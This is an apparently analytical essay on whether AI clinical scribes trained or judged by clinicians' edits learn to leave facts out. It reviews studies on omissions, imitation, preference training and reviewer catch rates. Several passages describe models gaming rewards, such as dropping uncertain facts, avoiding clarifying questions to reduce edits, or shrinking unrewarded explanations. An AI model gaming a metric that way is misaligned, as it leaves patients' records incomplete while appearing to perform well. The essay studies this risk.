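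Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit a reward when real people use its work. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users who don't get what they need will complain, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for code, because a programmer who asks for a function and receives a question knows that the function is missing. It is much less convincing for a clinical note, because a doctor who has forgotten the patient's black stool won't report that the note omits it.

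### From code to prose

The incentive to write less carries over, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in prose. The researchers trained a model to explain whether content broke a rule and then give a true-or-false answer, but rewarded it only for the final answer. The explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were nearly empty. The experiment shows that a model can quickly stop writing text that the reward ignores, but not how reviewers affect training, because no one edited the explanations.

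Rewarding only accuracy can instead lead to padding. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model rewarded this way added true but less relevant facts. Rewarding relevance as well largely solved the problem. With both rewards, precision rose by 23.1 points and the amount of supported detail by 23%, and a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. When the researchers put more weight on detail, that share fell to 45.7%. To reward relevance in clinical notes, developers would need some way to identify which facts the next doctor will need.

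The comparison is weaker in other ways. Programmers keep typing what they had in mind when Tab shows nothing, but a doctor whose scribe leaves something out sees a note that looks finished. Missing code may also cause a test to fail, while no error message appears when a note omits a symptom.

Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question, but a scribe's "[confirm]" marker always requires an edit. A model trained to reduce edits would therefore learn not to ask, and its safest option would be to leave the fact out without mentioning it. This is harder to detect. Cursor could see the problem by counting how often Composer changed code, while a hospital would have to compare notes with what people said in the visits.

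### Fine-tuning on clinicians' replies

Imitation can also reduce coverage, even when nobody rewards a model for avoiding edits. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tested this with replies to patients' messages. They collected 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their clinicians from a health system's online portal from January 2020 to September 2024, each with a summary of the patient's chart. They used 144,000 for training and drew their test messages from the rest.

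The study used three test sets. One contained 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent. Another contained 300 real messages with new replies written by four primary care nurses, who were told to imagine they had unlimited time. The third, which the researchers could release publicly, contained 100 partly synthetic messages with replies written in the same way.

With help from doctors and nurses, the researchers identified eight themes in good replies, including empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medications, and contingency plans, such as whom to call if the patient feels dizzy. For the two sets of new replies, the clinicians filled in a separate text box for each theme, which probably encouraged them to include things they would otherwise have left out.

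To estimate how much a clinician would edit each draft, the researchers compared it with the clinician's reply. A language model looked for a match in the draft for each sentence of the reply. A sentence without a match counted as an expected addition, and anything left over in the draft counted as an expected deletion. Their content score, edit-F1, combines precision and coverage:

> precision = matches / (matches + deletions)
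>
> coverage = matches / (matches + additions)
>
> edit-F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose the clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has eight, and two of them match. The clinician would have to delete six sentences and add three. Precision is 2/8 or 25%, coverage is 2/5 or 40%, and edit-F1 is about 31%.

The model that did the matching agreed with human annotators about whether a match existed in 96% of 50 test examples. A similar score for themes measures only whether the draft and the reply cover the same kinds of content, even if the details differ.

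Unlike a real edit rate, edit-F1 counts every missing sentence as an addition, whether or not a busy clinician would have noticed the gap. This makes it better at finding omissions, but nobody in the study edited the drafts. It also penalizes a good reply that differs from the clinician's own. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average edit-F1 was only 0.24.

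Seegmiller and colleagues interpret their best scores of 0.25 and 0.26 as a 25–26% reduction in editing. The comparison is with deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply. In the example above, that would take 13 changes (eight deletions and five additions), while editing the draft takes nine, or 31% fewer. But a clinician starting from a blank page would only have to write five sentences. Deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, so the draft might still save time, but you can't tell from the score alone. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that a draft helps substantially only if physicians edit less than 30% of it.

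The researchers tested three small open models in five ways. They gave the models a simple prompt, a prompt that described the eight themes, or five similar past exchanges as examples. They also fine-tuned the models on all 144,000 training exchanges, then trained them further with preference pairs based on the themes. The content scores below are for the nurses' replies, and the last column is an average across all three test sets.

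| Method | Precision | Coverage | Edit-F1 | Drafts with a contingency plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Prompt describing the themes | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Five past exchanges as examples | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on past replies | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Fine-tuning, then theme-based preferences | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 25% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled precision but cut coverage from 0.26 to 0.16. The share of drafts with a contingency plan fell from 18% to 2%, compared with 22% of the clinicians' replies. Edit-F1, which combines precision and coverage, still rose, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the fine-tuned model over the simple prompt without seeing that it left more out.

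Much of what disappeared was probably unwanted. With the simple prompt, 89% of drafts contained a medical assessment and 82% a treatment plan, while clinicians included these in 34% and 19% of their replies. After fine-tuning, the figures for drafts fell to 23% and 26%. Fine-tuning therefore removed some useful content along with a large amount that clinicians hadn't asked for.

### Why this looks like imitation

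Fine-tuning trained the models only to reproduce clinicians' replies. It did not reward short drafts or few edits, so learning to avoid edits does not explain the loss of contingency plans.

The figure of 22% for clinicians is also misleading, because it averages three very different sets of replies:

| Replies | With a contingency plan | With a question about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to patients through the portal | 3% | 5% |
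| Nurses imagining unlimited time | 7% | 23% |
| Clinicians answering partly synthetic messages | 56% | 79% |
| Average | 22% | 36% |
| Drafts from the fine-tuned models | 2% | 2% |

The fine-tuned models learned from replies that clinicians had sent through the portal, and their drafts contained contingency plans about as often as those replies did, which imitation explains well. The drafts asked about symptoms somewhat less often than the clinicians' replies, perhaps because a model that writes the most likely reply tends to leave out content that appears in few examples.

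Real replies may be short for good reasons. A clinician might plan to phone the patient, or know something that isn't in the chart summary. Some clinicians told the researchers that contingency plans can burden patients more than they help. But clinicians often write under time pressure, and a model trained on their replies will reproduce the effects of that pressure even when the reviewer has time to write more.

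GitHub had a related problem when it first trained its code-editing model on finished code changes. The model often left unfinished code unchanged, which made it worse than a general model without the training. Finished changes don't show the intermediate steps programmers take, so GitHub collected recordings of people editing code instead.

A developer needs to change the reward if a model is gaming it by omitting things, but needs different examples if the model is imitating people who omit things.

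### Restoring questions and contingency plans

Seegmiller and colleagues changed the examples, using a method they call TADPOLE. They had the fine-tuned model draft replies to 8,000 training messages. For each theme, another language model then produced two new versions of 1,000 drafts, an improved one with more content on the theme and a worse one with such content removed. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the fine-tuned model to prefer one version over another.

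Among several kinds of preference pairs, those that favored the improved version over the original draft gave an edit-F1 of only 0.10 on the nurses' replies. Those that favored it over the worse version gave 0.14, perhaps because the larger contrast made it clearer what the model should include.

This training raised the share of drafts with a contingency plan from 2% to 25%. The share with questions about symptoms rose from 2% to 29%, and the share with questions about medications rose from 2% to 20%. Such questions can change a patient's care. The Dartmouth article describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

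Coverage recovered much less, from 0.16 to 0.18. The drafts now contained the right kinds of content more often, but usually not the particular questions or advice the nurses had written. The additions may have been generic, or different clinicians may give different advice.

The additional content also didn't make the drafts more similar to what clinicians send. On the replies from the portal, the theme-trained models scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned ones, with an edit-F1 of 0.14 against 0.15 for content and 0.59 against 0.62 for themes. The differences are small, but they suggest that a hospital judging drafts by their similarity to past replies might reject a model that asks more questions.

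### Simulated users who edit for style

The early experiments on learning from edits can't show whether a model leaves out important facts. In 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which a writing assistant tries to infer a user's preferences from past edits. After a user edits a draft, their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that would explain the changes. For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks and adds a summary of them to the prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged.

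CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an assistant that didn't learn. But the simulated user edited only for style, so these figures don't show whether the drafts were complete. Four of the user's nine preference lists specified brief, concise or short text, so leaving things out could even reduce edits.

The researchers also had three people edit a sample of summaries, but told them to follow the same style preferences and leave alone any summary that already met those preferences. They made no edits to 60% of CIPHER's summaries. This supports the claim that CIPHER had learned the assigned style, but the editors weren't told to look for missing facts.

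CIPHER could also reinforce an omission if a real reviewer overlooked it. When a draft receives few or no edits, the method counts the preference description it used as a good one and stores it for similar tasks. If that description was "brief, key points only" and the doctor didn't notice that a symptom was missing, CIPHER would use the same description again.

Misra and colleagues' later experiments used the same two tasks, with strong users who edited thoroughly and weak users who edited only partially. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, trained a small Llama model on them, and tested it on strong users. The table shows the average number of edits per word of draft.

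| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

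Preference pairs worked better than imitation when users made only partial edits, probably because a partly edited text can be better than the draft without being good enough to copy. But models trained on preference pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to cut off the repetition. Training on strong users' preferences made summaries worse than no training.

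The researchers did not test reinforcement learning to minimize edit distance, which they found difficult to implement. Of the methods considered, it most clearly rewards a model for omitting uncertain facts. The closest system they tested, in the last row of the table, tries several trained models during use and increasingly picks the one whose drafts have been edited least. With simulated users who edit for style, it finds the model that best matches their style, but with doctors who correct errors and overlook omissions, it could end up choosing the model that omits the most.

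### Training on edits that add missing facts

Imitation can also make drafts longer and more complete, as in the experiments by Jeong and colleagues on summaries of hospital stays. This happened mainly because their simulated editor had to add any detail that was in the clinician's own summary but missing from the draft, and could remove extra details only if they were redundant, wordy or of little clinical value. Its instructions were to keep the length roughly the same, but the edited versions of one model's drafts averaged 305 words, up from 107.

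Fine-tuning on the edited texts significantly increased coverage of the clinicians' summaries for all three models tested. As with the portal replies, the models learned to imitate their training texts, but these texts came from an editor that caught every omission.

The choice of edits also affected the results. When the researchers removed edits that seemed to reflect personal preference and edits that added unsupported information, one model's summaries fell from an average of 220 words to 177 and were generally less similar to the clinicians' summaries.

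A language model labeled which edits were personal, and it agreed with nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on 16. Whether a detail is necessary or a matter of taste is often a judgment call, so a developer who removes "personal" edits from training data may also remove edits that restored facts the draft should have included.

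## Whether reviewers notice what is missing

Developers who train on edits and hospitals that use edits to judge drafts both rely on reviewers to restore missing facts. In the model described earlier, omitting a fact reduces editing when the fact's chance of being wrong is higher than the addition rate divided by the catch rate. The effect of omission therefore depends largely on how far apart these two rates are in practice.

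### Recognition and recall

There are good reasons to expect a large gap between the two rates. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports an experiment in which medical residents read scripted visits aloud to two commercial scribes and reviewed the 44 draft notes for errors. Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find, because finding one means recalling a detail of the visit, while finding a wrong statement only requires recognizing a problem in the text. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), repeats the argument.

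In the knee visit, the sentence "No black stool last week" gives the doctor something to compare with memory, and a draft without it gives no such prompt. This is an explanation rather than a measurement, though. Biro's data contain only the errors the residents found, so they can't show how many omissions the residents overlooked.

Older psychology research supports the idea that people have trouble noticing what is missing. Around 1970, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed by a single mark. The pigeons learned easily when the mark signaled food, but had great difficulty when its absence did. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and later experiments also found it in human adults. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the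 researchers removed several major branches, people should have judged "all other problems" to be much more likely, but they raised their estimates only a little. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

A doctor reviewing a note, unlike someone reading a diagram, was at the visit and may remember what the note leaves out. Catching a wrong statement can also require memory. Anyone would question "ibuprofen 4,000 mg twice daily", but "No black stool last week" is normal in a note, and a doctor who has forgotten the patient's answer will probably read past it. The gap between how often doctors catch errors and how often they catch omissions should therefore be large when the errors are implausible and small when they are plausible.

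### Errors planted in replies to patients

Biro and several colleagues ran a more direct test in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to review and edit the drafts. Four drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

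- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed on average two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four.

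Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have changed something else and left the error in. In a hospital's edit log, their edits would count against the draft but wouldn't reveal the error.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) show that automated judges detect omissions much less well than false statements. But they say the physicians in the study caught both at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each, and they interpret this as evidence that people aren't especially prone to missing omissions. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, though they acknowledge that the comparison is only indicative.

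The published details fit this reading. The drug name and the vaccination advice are objective errors, and no more than 7 of the 20 physicians (35%) caught either. Medical Economics describes the error in the ketoacidosis reply as an omission, and 5 of the 20 (25%) flagged it. The blood clot reply also lacked an urgent warning, and at most 7 physicians caught the problem.

But the study is too small to establish that the rates are equal. With 20 physicians, 5 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%, and 7 in 20 is compatible with about 18% to 57%. Physicians might catch omissions half as often as objective errors, or they might catch omissions more often than objective errors. The result also depends on which errors the researchers chose. A misspelled drug name is easy to overlook, and a wrong dose might have drawn more corrections.

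The omissions were also unusually easy to recognize. The ketoacidosis draft discussed stomach viruses instead of giving a warning, and a physician could object to that. The child's symptoms were in the message, so the physician needed medical judgment but didn't have to remember anything from a visit. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about whether reviewers notice missing warnings in replies, but much weaker evidence about whether they notice the absence of a fact that only the patient mentioned, such as the black stool.

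Most of the drafts were fine, which may have made the physicians less careful. Biro and colleagues suggest this, noting that people become more complacent about automation as it gets more reliable. In the survey afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. If better drafts make reviewers less attentive, a hospital's edit rate could fall after an upgrade partly because reviewers are checking less carefully.

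### Clinicians with the source open

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied errors that the model Llama 3.3 had made on its own when summarizing conversations from medical visits and records of hospital stays. Three clinicians read each source and its summary, highlighted important source sentences that the summary lacked, and edited the summary. Software flagged likely errors in some reviews, and the clinicians had no help in the other 38.

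Without help, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source didn't support. These rates are again similar, and both are higher than in the study of patient messages. The higher rates aren't surprising, since the clinicians had the source open and instructions to look for gaps. They also spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, while O'Kane and colleagues cite an average of 4.5 minutes for editing a scribe's note in simulations.

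There are reasons to doubt both figures. The three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and they found very different shares of the omissions (70%, 63% and 20%). They also highlighted about 33 sentences per review, of which only 15.2% were omissions according to the answer key. At their average pace of 8.4 seconds per source sentence, 11.4 minutes is enough for about 80 sentences, so they highlighted roughly 40% of the source. Someone who highlighted 40% of the sentences at random would find about 40% of the omissions, which makes 50.4% less impressive than it looks. Some of the other highlights may have been real gaps, though, since GPT-5 wrote the answer key, using a single human-written summary as a guide.

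The 47% may overstate how often clinicians noticed false sentences. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change false sentences whether or not the clinician noticed the errors. In the reviews with flags, the clinicians edited 51% of the false sentences the software had flagged and 58% of those it hadn't, which also suggests that many of these edits were not responses to a particular error.

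Reviewers may also highlight a gap without filling it. Editing reduced the omission rate by only about 12 percentage points, with or without flags, according to a GPT-5 check of 70 of the edited summaries. The highlighting rate is therefore at best an upper limit on the addition rate.

### Errors planted in radiology reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 radiologists proofread 100 emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. The errors for each radiologist to find included 12 omissions and 8 insertions (incorrect words or phrases). The rest were spelling mistakes, left-right confusions, and other slips such as wrong units.

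Adding up the results for all 12 radiologists gives detection rates of 61.8% for omissions (89 of 144), 62.5% for insertions (60 of 96) and 65.1% for all errors other than omissions. The paper's text gives one resident a lower omission score than its table does, but using that score would reduce the overall omission detection rate only to 60.4%.

Experience mattered more than the type of error. Residents found 44% of omissions and 41% of insertions, while senior radiologists found 75% and 88%. The gap between 75% and 88% may mean little, since it is based on eight insertions per person.

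However, these omissions were visible within the report. In one example, the findings section described fluid in the sinuses but the conclusion read "Normal study". A reader can spot this by comparing the two paragraphs, without looking at the scan. In another kind, a missing "no" turned "no fracture" into "fracture". *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* defines omissions similarly and explicitly excludes findings missing from the whole report, which is the group that corresponds to the black stool.

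Proofreading for planted errors is also easier than routine review. Shen and colleagues used a language model to check 800 ordinary reports and found 117 real errors, or about 15 per 100, compared with 64 per 100 in the test. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier experiment in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of planted errors and less senior ones 80.0%, but those figures combine omissions with other types of error.

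| Experiment | What reviewers could check | Missing content | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, replies to patients | The patient's message | 25% caught the ketoacidosis error | At most 35% caught either objective error |
| Bedi and colleagues, medical summaries | The full source | 50.4% highlighted | 47% removed or rewritten |
| Shen and colleagues, radiology reports | Other parts of the same report | 61.8% detected | 62.5% detected |

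The experiments consistently show that reviewers miss many errors of both kinds. None finds a large difference between the two, but none tests the hardest case, in which a clinician has to remember something the patient said that appears nowhere in the draft. The first row comes closest to measuring an addition rate, because the physicians had to fix the reply themselves. None of the experiments included planted vague wording, so they don't show how often reviewers would make a hedged statement specific.

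### Delay, source access and draft length

To add a missing fact, a reviewer has to have it in mind, notice that the draft lacks it, and decide that it is worth typing:

> addition rate = chance of remembering the fact × chance of noticing the gap × chance of deciding to fill it

Delay mainly affects whether the reviewer remembers the omitted detail. Biro says that clinicians who review their notes after seeing several patients may find it hard to recall what was omitted, but did not measure the effect. Suppose that a doctor who reviews the note right after the knee visit has an 80% chance of remembering the black stool, a 50% chance of then noticing that it is missing, and a 75% chance of then adding it. The addition rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30%. If waiting until the evening lowers the chance of remembering to 30%, the addition rate falls to about 11%.

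The catch rate would probably fall too, but by less, because a wrong statement can jog the doctor's memory. If it fell from 60% to 45%, the threshold above which omission reduces editing would drop from 50% to 25%. The same scribe could therefore reduce edits by omitting doubtful facts from notes that doctors sign in the evening, but not from notes they sign between patients.

A doctor with access to the source record can search it instead of relying on memory. This should raise both rates, since the doctor can look up the patient's answer whether the draft gets it wrong or leaves it out. But the doctor can check a wrong statement by finding one passage, while looking for omissions means going through the whole source. In one dataset of hospital discharge summaries that Bedi and colleagues used to test their software, the sources average 358 sentences, and reading one would take about 50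 minutes at the clinicians' pace. A busy doctor is more likely to check a few suspicious statements, which would raise the catch rate but have little effect on the addition rate.

A longer draft probably also makes gaps harder to notice. The doctor can judge whether a statement is wrong when reading it, but has to read the whole note to be sure that a fact is missing. Clinical notes are repetitive. In the notes that Fox and colleagues checked, 32% of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place. When they deleted the main statement of a fact but left another full mention elsewhere, the remaining mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases. They found no published figures on how well people detect such partial omissions.

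Short drafts are quicker to read, but whether their gaps stand out depends on the wording. One summary in the study by Bedi and colleagues contains the line "Current medications for heart failure (not specified)", which shows the reader that something is missing and needs filling in. The same summary leaves out the patient's confirmation that he has had no vision problems since cataract surgery, with nothing to mark the gap. An empty heading such as "Allergies" also makes a gap visible, so the reader only has to recognise it rather than remember what should be there. Stock phrases such as "Medications reviewed" hide the missing details.

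Finally, a reviewer may notice that a fact is missing and decide it doesn't belong in the note. Clinicians often disagree about what belongs. When two of them independently marked the important omissions in summaries of visits, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some omissions that an experiment counts as missed therefore reflect a difference of opinion about what the note needs.

### Uncounted omissions at equal catch rates

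Even if reviewers catch omissions and wrong statements equally often, most omissions can go uncounted. In the 44 notes that Biro studied, the residents found 127 errors, 88 of them omissions. If a doctor signing these notes fixed 30% of each kind, the doctor would restore about 26 missing facts and correct about 12 other errors, leaving about 62 facts out of the signed notes.

The proportion of errors that are omissions varies widely between studies. *One note in three* (2026) reports 23.1% in its own audit and 54% to 86% in earlier ones. The table applies the lowest and highest of these figures to the same 127 errors.

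| Share of errors that are omissions | Missing facts in drafts | Facts the doctor adds | Facts still missing | Total errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 29 | 9 | 20 | 38 |
| 69% (Biro's notes) | 88 | 26 | 62 | 38 |
| 86% | 109 | 33 | 76 | 38 |

The doctor fixes 38 errors in every case, so if each fix takes the same number of words, the edit count is the same. A hospital that looks only at this count can't tell whether the signed notes lack 20 facts or 76.

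In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts, and they reported missing information more often than invented information. Clinicians therefore do notice some omissions, but the summaries may have contained many more omissions than inventions, so the comments don't show that omissions are easier to notice.

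Edit counts would still be more useful for comparing systems if reviewers caught omissions as often as errors, because a system that left out doubtful facts would then receive more edits than one that stated them.

But this depends on reviewers catching errors and adding missing facts at similar rates. If a system states 100 facts that each have a 40% chance of being wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors, they make 12 corrections on average. If another system omits all 100 facts and reviewers add 10% of them, they make 10 additions, and the signed notes are missing the other 90. A study of 20 physicians and four flawed drafts could easily miss a difference between a 30% catch rate and a 10% addition rate.

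## Edits and omissions in AI-drafted clinical notes

A clinic has to rely on physicians' reports and software counts to judge its AI drafts because, unlike researchers who plant errors in an experiment, it doesn't already know what each draft gets wrong. The pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024 collected both kinds of data on the same scribe.

### Ratings and edits at Davis

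The survey asked physicians about four kinds of error. A draft could omit something the physician would have written, contain invented information (a hallucination), misstate or misattribute something people did say (an accidental inclusion), or treat a group of patients unfairly (bias). Physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. Taylor reports these results for the 356 rated notes:

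| Error | Notes with the error | Share of rated notes | Rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Omissions were the most frequent type of error, but physicians rated only 11% of them 4 or 5 for harm, compared with 22% of hallucinations. One serious omission was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Physicians reported 74 commissions (hallucinations and accidental inclusions combined), slightly more than the number of omissions.

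The figure of 18% is probably too low, because physicians rated their notes from memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

The vendor's edit figures cover 960 notes. In the median note, physicians changed 9.0% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Taylor did not match the ratings with the edit figures note by note, so the data don't show whether physicians signed most of the incomplete drafts as they were or fixed most of them. Even if the 18% and the 14.9% applied to the same notes, anywhere from none to all of the unedited notes could contain an omission.

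A note may also go unedited because nobody read it. The University of California, San Francisco, has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

The results by specialty are a better, though still rough, test of whether edits track quality. Each note starts with a quality score of 4, one point for each of the four kinds of error, and loses 0.2 points for each step of severity in the reported problems.

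| Specialty | Notes rated | Lowest score | Notes with edit figures | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otolaryngology | 26 | 4.00 | 21 | 34.4% |
| Pediatrics | 18 | 3.00 | 4 | 22.4% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 1.40 | 364 | 9.5% |
| Family practice | 182 | 1.80 | 571 | 8.3% |

The ear, nose and throat doctors changed about a third of the words in a typical note, yet gave the top score to every draft they rated. Family doctors changed far less, and one of their drafts scored 1.80, which a note can get only if it has at least three kinds of error. A hospital that judged the scribe by its edit rate would have concluded that it worked worst for the ear, nose and throat doctors.

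The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. Across all specialties, 68% of rated notes scored 4, so the chance of all 26 notes scoring 4 would be less than one in 10,000 if the notes were independent. But the 26 notes came from only three physicians, who may have been generous raters. These physicians may also have edited heavily for reasons that don't count as errors, such as adding examination findings they never spoke aloud, but Taylor doesn't say what they changed.

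Taylor proposes watching the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. This treats the edit rate partly as a measure of the reviewer. That seems right to me only if draft quality is measured separately, since better drafts would also raise the share left unedited.

 The health system is now looking at whether the vendor's figures correlate with physicians' ratings.

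### What clinicians changed at Irvine

Guo and colleagues compared AI drafts with final notes word by word for 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine, and found 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. A single edit can cover several words. They sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the counts show what kinds of edits clinicians make but not how often they edit.

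Counting only insertions understates how often clinicians added missing detail, because some replacements add it too. Changing "Cramping" to "Cramping at night" counts as an insertion. But when one clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving an epilepsy drug a usable dose, and another changed "used the medication" to "used Qsymia", both edits counted as replacements.

Specialists often added detail to drafts that were too generic for their field. A hand surgeon replaced a general description of symptoms with measurements for each finger and named the planned operation. Cardiologists added what patients could do before they became breathless or had chest symptoms. Leaving out such details clearly made work for clinicians, who had to type them in.

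In Guo and colleagues' interviews at Irvine, 25 of the 30 clinicians talked about editing for precision or completeness. One said that edits to the patient's history were usually "pertinent negatives" the scribe had missed, meaning symptoms the patient had denied. Clinicians also gave financial reasons for editing. A neurosurgeon needed the note to show how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers ask for this before approving an operation. Another clinician said that discussing treatments the patient doesn't choose still takes time, and the note has to mention the discussion to justify the bill.

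These incentives probably raise the addition rate for some facts much more than for others. A clinician has a financial reason to check that the draft records the weeks of physical therapy, but no comparable reason to check for the black stool in the knee visit. An AI scribe tuned to reduce edits could learn to record facts that support the bill and still omit symptoms.

The addition rate can't be calculated from the Irvine data. The calculation requires the number of facts missing from the drafts, including those that clinicians never restored, and the researchers couldn't count these because they did not have audio of the visits.

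### Qualified, vague and shorter drafts

Clinicians at Irvine also made drafts less certain. They changed "due to" to "likely due to" and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". A draft that already contained these qualifiers would have needed fewer such edits.

Hedging would prevent few edits, however. Only 4.1% of the edited passages changed in certainty. In the larger Irvine dataset, Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians replaced no hedging terms in about 90% of note sections. Where clinicians did change these terms, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. Most often, they replaced "likely" with "possibly", which they did 71 times. A scribe that qualified everything would prevent some edits and cause others, and the net effect would depend on the specialty. Dermatologists tended to add doubt when they edited, while endocrinologists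 tended to remove it.

Vague wording, by contrast, can prompt edits, such as the change from "used the medication" to "used Qsymia". In the interviews, clinicians complained about drafts that mentioned a "fractured wrist" without saying where the fracture was, or that reduced a detailed discussion of side effects to "risks". The evidence from Irvine therefore suggests that honest qualifiers prevent a few edits, while vague wording leads to edits when clinicians notice it. It doesn't show how often they miss vague wording.

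Shorter drafts would probably save more editing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* compares 35,439 drafts from Irvine with their final versions. Editing reduced the number of clinical terms by 29.1% and everyday terms by 28.1%. Zhou and colleagues similarly counted more dropped sentences (216,199) than inserted ones (165,939), although a heavily rewritten sentence counts as both dropped and inserted.

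The possible saving varies by section:

| Section of the note | Everyday terms deleted | Clinical terms added per section |
|---|---|---|
| History of the illness | 43.5% | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 34.7% | 9.2 |

Cutting text from the history section of an AI draft would avoid many deletions and require relatively few additions. Cutting text from the plan is more likely to raise the scribe's edit rate, because clinicians already add more there.

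In the model described earlier, omitting an almost certainly correct fact reduced editing if reviewers would otherwise have deleted it more than about one time in eight. The deletion rates at Irvine are far above that, but they count terms rather than facts. A clinician who deletes "she recalls an instance when" may keep everything that matters in the sentence. The rates therefore show that the drafts had a lot of text to trim, but not that clinicians considered 40% of the facts unnecessary.

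AI drafts can already be short enough. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, so shortening these drafts would have prevented very few deletions. Some of the added words may have been examination findings or test results that were not available to the scribe.

### Why audits disagree about omissions

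Audits check the notes themselves for errors, whether or not a clinician would have corrected them. In several audits, most errors were omissions. Biro reports that omissions made up 83% of errors for one commercial scribe and 54% for another. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, which tested five products on simulated visits, reports an average of 76.3%. The highest figure, 86.3%, comes from a test of ChatGPT-4 on visit transcripts.

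The August 2026 audit *One note in three* puts the share at only 23.1%. It checked 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations.

The share of errors that are omissions depends on how many other errors the auditor counts. Suppose a note omits three facts. If an auditor also finds one invented statement, omissions are 75% of the errors. If a second auditor searches harder for inventions, wrong dates and misplaced text and finds seven such errors, omissions are 30% of the errors in the same note.

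The audits searched in different ways. The test of ChatGPT-4 scored notes against a list of the key facts in each case. This method is good at finding omissions because the auditor looks for every fact on the list, but it can miss an invented statement about something else. For *One note in three*, an AI model searched every note twelve times: once for omissions, ten times for other problems such as wrong doses or invented content, and once with an open-ended search.

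The searches produced 13,678 possible errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two other AI reviewers, one running the same model as the search, then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 remained. The reviewers upheld 24.6% of the possible inventions but 6.1% of the possible omissions from the dedicated searches. A reviewer can check for an invention by reading the transcript, but for an omission must also decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

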